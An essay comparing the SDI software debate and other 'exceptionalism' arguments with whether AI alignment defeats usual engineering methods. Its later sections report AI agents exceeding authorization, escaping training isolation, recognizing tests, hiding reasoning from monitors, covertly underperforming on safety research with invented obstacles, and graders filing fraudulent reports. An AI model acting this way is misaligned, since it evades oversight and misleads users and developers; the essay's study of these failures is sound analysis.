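In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would remove the threat of nuclear missiles. The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), considered putting sensors and weapons in orbit as well as on the ground. Software would have to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and assign weapons to targets. According to *Summer Study 1985* (1985), by the Eastport Study Group, a panel advising the programme on computing, a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, its warheads then coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and the last chance to stop them may last only 40 seconds.

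The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from the panel before it reported. Parnas (1985) argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that nobody would be able to trust the software, and said that his conclusions did not rest on politics. He listed six characteristics of the system, each of which removes something software engineers normally rely on.

| Characteristic | What engineers could no longer do |
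|---|---|
| Nobody can know before the battle how targets and decoys will behave | write the program to a precise specification |
| The enemy may disable parts of the network, and nobody can predict which | estimate failure rates from experience and add backups to match |
| Nobody can test the system realistically before its first use | find errors under field conditions |
| The war will be too short for people to correct the program | repair errors in service |
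| Deadlines are absolute, but the amount of computing depends on the attack | schedule the work in advance for the worst case |
| Many sensors and weapons have complex software of their own, which will keep changing | combine parts that stay the same |

Parnas thought that some computer systems had become reliable only because programmers repaired them in the field. In Vietnam, for example, programmers had left notes on the walls of the trucks that carried military computers. There would be no time for such repairs in a nuclear war lasting half an hour.

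He didn't think calculation could predict how the software would behave in untested conditions. A slightly heavier lorry bends a bridge slightly more, so engineers can calculate what happens between the loads they have tested. But software can behave quite differently after a tiny change in its input. Mathematical proof needs a specification, which would be hard to write because what the software had to do would depend partly on Soviet tactics.

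Parnas's six items overlap, since the unknown targets, the damaged network and the unpredictable workload all come mainly from having an enemy. But he did not include them just to make the list longer. He told a Senate subcommittee that people could build reliable software when they knew all the requirements and could predict the conditions, as they could for the telephone system. He was therefore arguing that particular methods were missing, and did not claim that all large programs fail.

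### Telephones and newspapers

Defenders of SDI replied that engineers had faced these difficulties before. Solomon Buchsbaum, an executive at AT&T Bell Laboratories, said that comparable systems on the ground had demonstrated most or all of the essential attributes, and that the public telephone network was the best comparison.

The computer scientist John McCarthy drafted several replies, which are filed under his initials. JMC (1985), in *Computing for SDI*, complained that opponents were raising arguments "of a general character" against a system whose requirements nobody yet knew. The draft cites AT&T's program for electronic switching, which worked when the company turned it on even though nobody had tested it from end to end. Ten days later, JMC (1985), in *Statement on SDI*, added that no principle of computer science forbids 10 million or 100 million lines of correct code. His figure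 for the size of the AT&T program changed from about 10 million instructions in the July draft to nearly 50 million lines in the August one.

The telephone network was a poor analogy for SDI. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a report for the US Congress, compared the two on seven characteristics of dependable systems, including long use, a predictable environment and failures with minor consequences. The network had all seven. SDI lacked five, and nobody could yet judge whether it would have the other two, a simple design and a disciplined development process.

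People who designed and maintained AT&T's switches had also told Congress that new equipment rarely worked reliably at first. They said their software went into service with about one error in every thousand lines, a rate that would mean about 50,000 errors in a program of 50 million lines. AT&T could correct its software errors over years of use and reroute calls while it repaired a switch.

The Office of Technology Assessment also reported that it knew of no system that engineers had developed under SDI's combination of constraints. The software would have to control weapons by itself, operate amid nuclear explosions, meet threats that nobody could specify well in advance, and succeed in its first real battle. The office concluded that there was a significant probability of catastrophic failure in that battle, meaning a loss of at least 90% of the system's performance. It also explained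 why peacetime tests and simulations would leave the important questions open, which matters because novelty alone would not justify its conclusion.

Another reply, JMC's draft *Statement on SDI* (December 1985), relied on base rates. It proposed finding out what share of the failures, delays and cost overruns in earlier large systems had come from software. The draft admits that nobody on either side seemed to have done such a survey, and offers only impressions from newspapers, which suggested that hardware caused far more trouble. The survey was a good idea and might have shown that Parnas was too pessimistic about military software in general. But most of the systems surveyed would have had the realistic tests and repairs that SDI lacked.

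### A looser design

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas left, had a better answer because it directly addressed the lack of a full test. It agreed that nobody could test the whole defence short of a war, but pointed out that nobody could fully test America's own nuclear missiles either. If one type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 flights, planners can expect about four in five to succeed in a war, because one missile's fault doesn't usually cause another's.

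The panel proposed building the defence in the same way, from groups of satellites, with each group able to fight on its own. Engineers could test one group and infer how the whole system would perform. Two groups might sometimes shoot at the same missile, but in the panel's preliminary simulations the defence needed only about 20% more shots than it would with perfect coordination.

Parnas and the panel disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Several contractors had proposed designs that relied on close coordination between all the parts. The panel judged that these designs needed excessively sophisticated software and that nobody could test them adequately. It remained optimistic because it thought a different design would make testing useful.

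It is doubtful that this would have been enough. The panel still wanted the groups to coordinate while warheads were in space, so that no area on the ground would face too many at once. It admitted that this coordination would be hard to test except by simulation. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the analysis behind the 20% figure was not available, and that a unit that receives less information from others may need more complicated software.

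Test flights of separate missiles also don't include an enemy looking for a flaw that all the missiles share. The panel hoped that using different manufacturers would prevent shared flaws, but Knight and Leveson found, with 27 versions of one program, that separate programming teams often make the same mistakes.

The two sides also had different standards for success. If 10,000 warheads came and the defence stopped 99.9% of them, ten would still get through. Reagan's proposal was meant to let the country give up deterrence, and Parnas (1986), in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, argued that a defence it could not trust would not allow that. JMC observed that an imperfect defence could still help to deter an attack, which could be true even if Parnas was right. Cohen and Seitz (1986), replying for the panel in *Star Wars Software*, complained that Parnas and another critic, Herbert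 Lin, were answering their own concerns rather than the panel's report, and said that proposing national policy had not been the panel's job.

### What later events tested

The United States never built the full system, so nobody found out whether its software would have worked in its first battle. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and American planners turned to smaller defences. But later events tested some of the related claims.

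The telephone network became a less reassuring example in January 1990. After a faulty software update, an AT&T switch recovering from a minor problem sent out messages that crashed its neighbours, which then crashed others as they recovered. About half of the company's long-distance calls failed for nine hours. The outage showed that linked units don't always fail separately. But these switches all ran the same software, and the Eastport panel wanted to avoid that kind of uniformity.

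In February 1991 an American Patriot battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 soldiers. The battery had been running for about 100 hours without a restart, and a tiny rounding error in its clock had grown to a third of a second, so it looked for the missile in the wrong place. Corrected software arrived the next day. The failure fit Parnas's earlier warning that real use would reveal errors that tests had missed. But the war was long enough for engineers to send a repair, so the failure doesn't show what happens when they can't.

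Air defences in Israel and Ukraine have since shot down many missiles in battle, which shows that software can direct such a defence. But these systems have been in use for years, and their crews and engineers could learn from each attack. None has had to stop thousands of nuclear warheads, hidden among decoys, on its first day in use.

### The law of the horse

In the 1990s some lawyers thought that the internet needed a separate body of law, because it crossed borders, let people hide who they were and made copying almost free. The American judge Frank Easterbrook replied in "Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse" (1996). He argued that a course on the law of the horse would be shallow. It would collect cases about people selling horses, racing them and being kicked by them, but the principles behind those cases come from the general law of sales, licences and injuries. He thought lawyers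 should work out sound rules for intellectual property and then apply them to computer networks.

Lawrence Lessig's 1999 reply didn't depend on cyberspace being unique. A ban on selling pornographic magazines to children relies on the seller being able to see when a customer is a child. A shopkeeper usually can, but a website at the time could not. Programmers could give websites a way to tell, for example by making browsers that indicated whether the user was a child. Lessig concluded more generally that software design controls what people do, alongside laws, customs and prices.

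Each of them was right about part of the law. Courts still decide most disputes over online sales with ordinary contract law. But the rule that holds publishers responsible for what they print assumes that someone reads the material before publication, which is unrealistic for a site with millions of users. In 1996 Congress gave such sites special protection from that rule.

Ryan Calo returned to the question in "Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw" (2015). He called a technology exceptional if bringing it into general use requires systematic change to the law to keep, or deliberately replace, an existing balance of values. He thought robots might qualify because they act physically, behave in useful ways that nobody programmed, and seem to people like social beings. He thought they were perhaps the first technology to combine existing software's ability to spread information freely with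 older machines' ability to injure people.

Calo's test is better than counting differences because it is based on which existing rules would stop working. It is less clear how many rules must stop working to meet the test. Aircraft, for instance, would have been trespassing constantly under the old doctrine that landowners own all the air above their land. The US Supreme Court rejected that doctrine in 1946, but careless pilots remained liable under much the same principles as careless drivers.

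In "The Path of Robotics Law" (2015), Jack Balkin doubted that technologies have essential qualities. He argued that what matters about a technology depends on how people use it, and that this use changes. In the 1990s, for example, lawyers worried that nobody could tell who was online, while many now worry about how much companies know about each user. The dispute over robots remains open. Some governments have written special rules for driverless cars, but people injured by these cars can often still sue under ordinary law.

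### Diaries of the future

Supporters of special privacy laws for genetic information argued that it predicts a person's future health, reveals facts about relatives and can expose people to discrimination. The lawyer George Annas compared DNA to a diary of the future, written in code.

The bioethicist Thomas Murray, who had led an American task force on genetics and insurance, popularized the name "genetic exceptionalism" for this view in 1997. He argued against it by showing that other medical information shared each of these features. High cholesterol also predicts illness, a case of tuberculosis also matters to the patient's family, and employers had also discriminated against people with HIV. Some defenders of special treatment replied that no other medical information had all of these features to the same degree.

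This reply doesn't help much for insurance. If it is unfair to charge someone more because of a disease they may get later, it is unfair whether or not the same test also gives information about their cousins. The features matter separately, so showing that each one occurs elsewhere is a good objection.

The law that followed illustrates the problem. In 2008 the US Congress barred health insurers and employers from discriminating based on genetic information. The law counted a family history of disease as genetic information, although doctors had recorded such histories long before anyone could read DNA. It did not protect people who were at risk because of high cholesterol. Two years later, Congress passed a more general law that stopped most health insurers from charging people more for an existing illness, whatever its cause.

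The combination matters more for privacy. Hospitals can often protect patients by removing names from records before sharing them with researchers. But DNA stays the same for life and relatives share much of it, so someone can sometimes recover a patient's name from a cousin's data. In 2013 a team led by the geneticists Melissa Gymrek and Yaniv Erlich identified nearly 50 people from supposedly anonymous genetic data, using public family-tree websites and other records. Removing names would have protected these people better if their data had not also contained clues to their families.

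### Computer ethics and wicked problems

The philosopher Walter Maner argued in 1996 that computers create some ethical problems that would not exist without them and have no satisfactory analogy elsewhere. For instance, a programmer might steal a fraction of a penny from each of a million bank accounts, which no thief could do without a computer. Herman Tavani replied in 2002 that a technology can have unique features without raising unique ethical problems. The programmer's method is new, but using it is still theft. Computer ethics became an established subject without anyone settling whether its problems were unique, which suggests that little depended on the answer.

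In 1973, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called problems like urban poverty "wicked" and listed ten properties that made an engineering approach to them fail. Many planners believed in this approach, which was to define a social problem, gather information and then work out a solution. Among other properties, a wicked problem has no definitive statement and no final test of a solution. Every attempt is also a "one-shot operation", since a city cannot easily remove a motorway it built to see how it works.

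"Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" lists being "essentially unique" as one of the ten properties of wicked problems. Two cities might seem to suit the same underground railway design, yet differ so much in commuting habits that it would work in only one of them. This is a reason to check before copying a design, but it doesn't show that copying usually fails.

Critics objected that many scientific problems have some of the ten properties too, that the properties come in degrees, and that few problems have them all. In 2012 Kelly Levin and colleagues called climate change "super wicked" and added four more properties to the list, including that time is running out. The warning against testing a motorway by building it is still useful, but so many people now call their problems wicked that the label is little help in deciding what to do.

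### When it helps to find each property elsewhere

In these disputes, people usually made more progress when someone named a method and explained why it would fail. Parnas said nobody could test the whole defence, so the Eastport panel looked for a design in which testing the parts would be enough. Geneticists could check whether removing names protected people, but nobody could check in the same way whether genetic information is special or whether computers raise unique ethical problems.

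Naming a method mainly made the claims easier to examine, and opponents could sometimes see what they would have to change. It did not guarantee that the claims were true. Parnas's main prediction is still untested, and Easterbrook was largely right about contracts.

The critics' most common reply, that each property is familiar, worked well when the properties mattered separately, as they did for Murray's insurers, but badly when one property ruled out the usual remedy for another. The telephone company could tolerate incompletely tested software because it could repair the network later. SDI would have had neither a realistic test nor time for repairs, so the telephone network's success offered little reassurance.

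However, these cases are few and hand-picked. They became famous partly because both sides had interesting arguments, and anyone sorting them now already knows how most of them turned out. Many other people have probably explained exactly why a familiar method would fail in their field, and their warnings were forgotten when the method worked. A fairer comparison would collect such claims from a broader source, such as a decade of engineering and law journals, and sort them by type before checking the outcomes.

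## Whether alignment's combination defeats the usual methods

Parnas listed what engineers could no longer do if they had to write software for a missile shield. We can make a similar list for AI, with better evidence, because AI companies have published a good deal about how their systems fail and how well people catch the failures.

| Method | What it requires | Property that threatens it |
|---|---|---|
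| Learning from failure | people notice a failure and survive it | one-shot stakes |
| Testing before release | the system behaves in use as it did in the test | adversarial pressure |
| Inspecting internals | people can interpret what they find | opacity |
| Formal proof | people can describe the system and its goal exactly | opacity |
| Redundancy | safeguards fail separately | adversarial pressure |
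| Safety case | people can list the hazards and get evidence about each | opacity and adversarial pressure |

### Learning from failure

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, did things nobody had authorized. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. During a test, another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it.

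People could recover from all of these failures, and OpenAI has learned from some of them. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorized to do. OpenAI reports that on this test GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, overstepped 48% of the time without the safeguards used in released products, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

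This is the best evidence that learning from failure works on current AI, but it is narrow. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks on a software supply chain in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI apparently fixed the failure it was looking for while a related one became more common.

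People also have to notice failures in time. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the July hack from Hugging Face, weeks after it happened. OpenAI discovered the payment from the wallet in September, almost three months after it was made and in the same month OpenAI launched Astra. An airline can learn from a near miss it hears about three months later, but the lesson is less useful if the airline has replaced its fleet in the meantime.

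Companies can also learn from one another's failures, if they publish them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the research organization METR, includes 24 incidents from public documents, along with others that METR discovered or heard about from companies. Of the 24, 21 came from Anthropic's safety reports and three from an OpenAI blog post. That probably reflects which companies publish their failures more than which companies' systems fail.

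OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that people respond to such problems only to the extent that the problems interfere with planned products. He thinks models will still get around their restrictions to finish a task when they can, and that this is the underlying problem.

There is a plausible reason fixes might not reach the underlying problem. In an essay that Forlini quotes, Bengio suggested that automated graders had rewarded cheating in earlier training because they didn't detect it. If so, training could teach models to cheat in whatever ways graders miss.

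People might not learn about the failure that matters most even from a thorough fix. In the published cases, agents overstepped to complete their tasks, and none of them could have taken over. A system that was waiting for real power, as Bob might in his mock dictatorship, would not yet have caused any incidents to study.

### Testing before release

Tests still catch a lot. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as planned, but it dropped that plan in September because internal tests found that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Mint.

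A good test result has become harder to interpret, however, because models increasingly recognize tests. In its written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra mentioned much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did that it might be in a test, according to the news site Transformer. Apollo Research, an independent organization that tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch, doubted how much its own results could show. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed even more signs of recognizing tests, according to an OpenAI safety report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

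Suppose a badly aligned model misbehaves in one test in five, while a well-aligned one never does. The bad model has a 0.8²⁰ chance, or about 1.2%, of passing 20 tests in a row, so 20 passes are strong evidence that a model is well aligned. But suppose the bad model recognizes nine tests in ten as tests and behaves perfectly in those. It then misbehaves in only one test in 50, and its chance of passing all 20 rises to 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Testers would need about 220 passes in a row to get evidence as strong as before, and no number of passes would be enough if the model recognized every test.

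Nobody knows how often current models recognize tests, partly because a model can recognize one without writing that down. But unless they recognize nearly all tests, testing is still useful, although adversarial pressure has made it weaker and more expensive.

In November 2026 OpenAI reported a different problem, which it called covert underperformance. Its researchers had noticed that Astra abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when they used it for safety research. The company then gave the model pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content but different names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable.

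According to OpenAI's report, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the other version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap between the two.

Open refusals explain little of the difference. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* that a 4.7-percentage-point gap remained after OpenAI excluded refusals and attempts in which Astra's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help. The gap fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also excluded attempts that expressed even brief ethical doubt.

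OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research, and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation. Safety research can involve work that looks harmful, such as training a model to evade monitors. Telling Astra to be careful also widened the gap by half. Soares was more alarmed and took the result as a sign that developers have no idea what is going on inside their models. Neel Nanda, who researches the internals of AI models, argued that an aligned model would have told the user that it didn't want to help.

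Whatever the cause, changing the labels on a task changed how well the model did it. Engineers testing a bridge don't have to worry that relabelling the test will change how the bridge performs. The result also weakens the hope that AI will help solve alignment, since researchers might give up on a good idea because a model had done poor work on it without their noticing.

OpenAI did measure the problem, which suggests that better tests can uncover behaviour that earlier ones missed. But it first noticed the problem on 20 August, two weeks before launching Astra, and published its results in November.

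Other failures will appear only after release. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, therefore proposes using AI to search users' responses for signs that a model has done something wrong. This makes up for some of the limits of testing, but only while people can recover from the failures it finds.

### Inspecting internals

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note that many researchers doubt that a system's behaviour alone can be strong enough evidence that it is safe, particularly if it might be deceptive. These researchers want to know how the system reaches its answers.

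A model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before it answers, is the easiest thing to inspect. OpenAI runs automated monitors over these notes. But Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that Astra is more likely than earlier models to conceal or disguise its reasoning, though it could not yet do so consistently on harder problems.

The evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which people told it to do so. OpenAI found that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than Sol, and found no sign that it hid reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. But Transformer reports that Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, said he was "deeply worried" because monitoring written reasoning has no good substitute.

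A substitute would probably have to examine the numbers inside the model. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traces how a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, reaches its answers. When it added 36 and 59, one part of the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had added them, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. The study shows why it is risky to rely on a model's own account of its reasoning. But the researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

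Inspection can also reveal a hidden aim. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the hidden aim, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This is encouraging, though the training data also helped, and an aim planted by researchers may be easier to find than one that developed on its own.

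Researchers may even be able to use inspection to make testing more reliable. For Anthropic's September 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to recognizing a test. Some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common, which suggests that the ordinary tests had made the model look safer than it was.

These models are now well behind the most capable ones. Bensinger reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in September 2026 that understanding exactly what models can do gets harder as they improve. OpenAI's safety report on Astra also called for ways to audit alignment that don't depend on written reasoning. So people can answer some specific questions about a model's internals, but they can't yet use them to work out its aims and predict what it will do in a new situation. The tools Anthropic hopes to have by 2027 would bring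 them much closer to doing that.

### Formal proof

Proving properties of ordinary software recently began to take much less human work. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude first had to fix bugs in some of them. An earlier project to verify the core of a single operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

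One of the new proofs shows that test programs built from a library for a type of computer chip cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such a proof is possible because people can define a memory error exactly, and because the program's text determines what it will do.

Proving something about a model's aims is harder, partly because most of what matters about its behaviour depends on the billions of numbers that its program multiplies. The program itself is ordinary software, and someone might prove that it performs every multiplication correctly, but we would learn little from that proof about what the model will do.

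A proof about the numbers themselves would have to cover an enormous network. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose networks, since people have long doubted that such methods are practical even for more modest software.

Nobody knows how to write an exact formula for "pursues what its developers intend", either. More transparent models wouldn't solve this, so opacity is only part of the reason that proof fails.

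We might instead prove something about behaviour, but a model can behave correctly for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right. A proof that it would reach the coin in every level of that kind would have been correct, but the agent would still have ignored a coin placed somewhere else.

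Proof is more promising for controlling agents. If agents can find security flaws, software proven to lack certain flaws gives them fewer ways out of a test environment. But proof can't close every route. A proof that a program has no memory errors would not have stopped an agent from using a wallet whose details were already public.

### Redundancy

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model got around the isolation that was supposed to keep it off the internet during training and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the training about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. Redundancy helped here, because the monitoring system caught what the isolation had failed to prevent. However, two and a half hours might be too long with a faster or more dangerous system.

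Isolation and monitoring are quite different safeguards, so there was some reason to expect them to fail separately. There is less reason to expect this when one AI model checks another. In the hospital case, an automated grader marked some of the agent's responses incorrect and others correct, but did not consistently flag the unauthorized access. According to Forlini, a model that OpenAI was using as a grader tried in October to upload fraudulent reports about its own findings.

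According to IT之家, OpenAI also found that one of the graders it used in training gave higher scores for covertly underperforming than for refusing openly or doing the whole task. OpenAI could not establish whether this grader had caused Astra's behaviour. If it had, a safeguard would have caused the failure it was supposed to prevent.

Separate copies of a model may not be independent either. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes models that, while searching for missing files, used an internal software repository to exchange requests between training runs that should have been separate. They never recovered the files, but engineers who counted on several copies to check one another would have been overconfident.

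Two models from one company probably have more in common than the separate programming teams that Knight and Leveson studied. The published incidents include too few successes to estimate how often a model and its monitor fail together, so although redundancy has clearly helped, nobody has a good estimate of how much. Engineers can make such joint failures less likely by combining different kinds of safeguards, such as a monitor, a spending limit and a person who must approve large transactions.

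### The safety case

A safety case combines the results of other methods into one argument. Many systems-safety engineers, who study how whole systems cause or prevent accidents, think their methods transfer to AI with some adaptation, despite the argument that AI undermines the assumptions behind safety cases.

In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues argued that the alignment researchers who borrowed the safety case had left out much of what made it useful. The British nuclear industry adopted it in 1965, and engineers have since developed it into an argument that they start when they design a system and maintain until they retire it. Alignment researchers have mostly used it to argue that they can release a finished model because their tests found nothing dangerous.

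Engineers test what happens when a bird hits an aircraft engine, but passengers are safe mainly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the engine's design. For an AI model, similar decisions might include removing information about weapons from its training data, or rejecting a design whose reasoning would be harder to monitor.

Feakins and colleagues recommend that developers list hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest and record who accepted the remaining risk. Their worked example includes deceptive alignment, where a model only appears aligned, and assigns it evidence from development, release and later use. They also cite a training method from OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1% in tests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing something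 else, and describes the method as an early one.

A developer could record the remaining 1% as an accepted risk, but the true rate may be higher, because the figure comes from tests and a model that recognizes tests may scheme more often elsewhere. Even a true rate of 1% would be far too high if a single case could lead to catastrophe.

Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the severity of an existential catastrophe would seem to be infinite. They turn to the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which developers may stop reducing a risk when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if a catastrophe were infinitely bad, no cost would be disproportionate, so developers could never stop. Someone still has to decide how much risk of a final failure is acceptable, and no other industry has set a standard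 for that.

A safety case can also be well written without anyone understanding the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry about this because people are under pressure to decide quickly and AI can now write convincing documents. They propose that whoever approves a system should have to show they can explain the safety argument, make predictions from it and challenge it. They have devised tests of this ability but have not yet tried them on anyone.

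The main example is an imaginary robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work alongside people. The company would benefit from a safety case for the AI model itself, but the leading developers don't publish these. Publishing them would not require any advance in alignment research.

Barrett and colleagues also observe that it can be useful to learn that people cannot understand a very advanced system. If engineers can't write a safety case because they don't understand the system, the method has still given them a good reason not to release it.

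*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) also supports the engineers. It reviews 383 papers and concludes that AI safety research naturally extends older work on safe technology. However, the largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, which includes agents that might resist correction. The review shows that ordinary methods help with many problems in AI, but it provides less evidence about the adversarial ones. It also covers research only up to November 2023.

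### How far each property holds

Whether the three properties defeat these methods depends on how fully AI systems have them.

| Property | Present systems | What the strongest version assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial pressure | partly | a system that outclasses its makers and hides its aims |
| One-shot stakes | hardly at all | a system that could take over |
| Opacity | mostly | research on model internals doesn't catch up |

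AI systems already face adversarial pressure from people who attack them. The evidence for pressure from the systems themselves is more mixed. Agents have bypassed controls to finish tasks, but there is little evidence that any has a lasting hostile aim. Anthropic tested its own and OpenAI's models in 2025 and found none that was "egregiously misaligned", though all of them behaved worryingly in some simulations.

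No AI failure has yet ended the chance to learn from it. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, may be the closest thing to a one-shot decision at present, because the developer can't recall them. OpenAI expects that many models, including open-source ones, will soon match the hacking abilities of its own. People could still respond to the damage from such a release, so the harm might be reversible even though the release isn't.

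All six methods are at least partly usable on present systems, though proof works only for software, not for aims. But the methods depend on one another. For instance, companies can tolerate imperfect tests because they can learn from the failures that the tests miss. If failures became irreversible while models remained opaque and recognized nearly every test, companies could no longer rely on learning from failures to make up for unreliable tests.

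### Is AI a normal technology?

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal over decades but remained tools. They think engineers can control AI with familiar methods, such as circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety limit and rules that limit its access to what it needs.

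They also think a badly misaligned system would be shut down long before anyone trusted it with something important, because organizations give a technology serious responsibilities only after it has proved reliable in less serious ones. In their example, a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it.

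This argument partly fits what happened to OpenAI in 2026, when the company found misbehaviour, stopped some of its work and held back a model. But Narayanan and Kapoor expected the risks to come mainly from how people deploy AI rather than how they develop it. Martin reports that the cases OpenAI disclosed in September had largely arisen while it was developing and testing its systems. The hack of Hugging Face also began in a test, so an agent damaged another company before anyone had reason to trust it.

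Scott Alexander and colleagues replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people, including doctors, were already using chatbots for serious work without waiting for institutions to approve. Other critics add that competition gives developers a reason to release systems before they are reliable, and that slow adoption is evidence about institutions and doesn't show that the technology is ordinary.

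Gradual trust also gives little protection against a deceptive system. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and point out that defenders can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect it. Both advantages are real, but people can still interpret only part of what they find inside a model, and AI graders have missed misbehaviour or misbehaved themselves, so even if deception is an engineering problem, engineers may not solve it in time.

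The two sides disagree most about how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will be meaningfully more capable than people using AI, and they predicted that it would not greatly outperform trained people at forecasting. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) reported a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, whereas the professionals had been well ahead in spring 2025. The prediction has held so far, but only narrowly.

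If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limits of AI, no system will be able to defeat everyone who tries to stop it, and people will be able to keep learning from failures. If they are wrong, good results on weaker systems will be much less reassuring. They say they don't know what will come after the world they describe, in which AI is far more advanced than today's but not superintelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares worry mainly about that later period.
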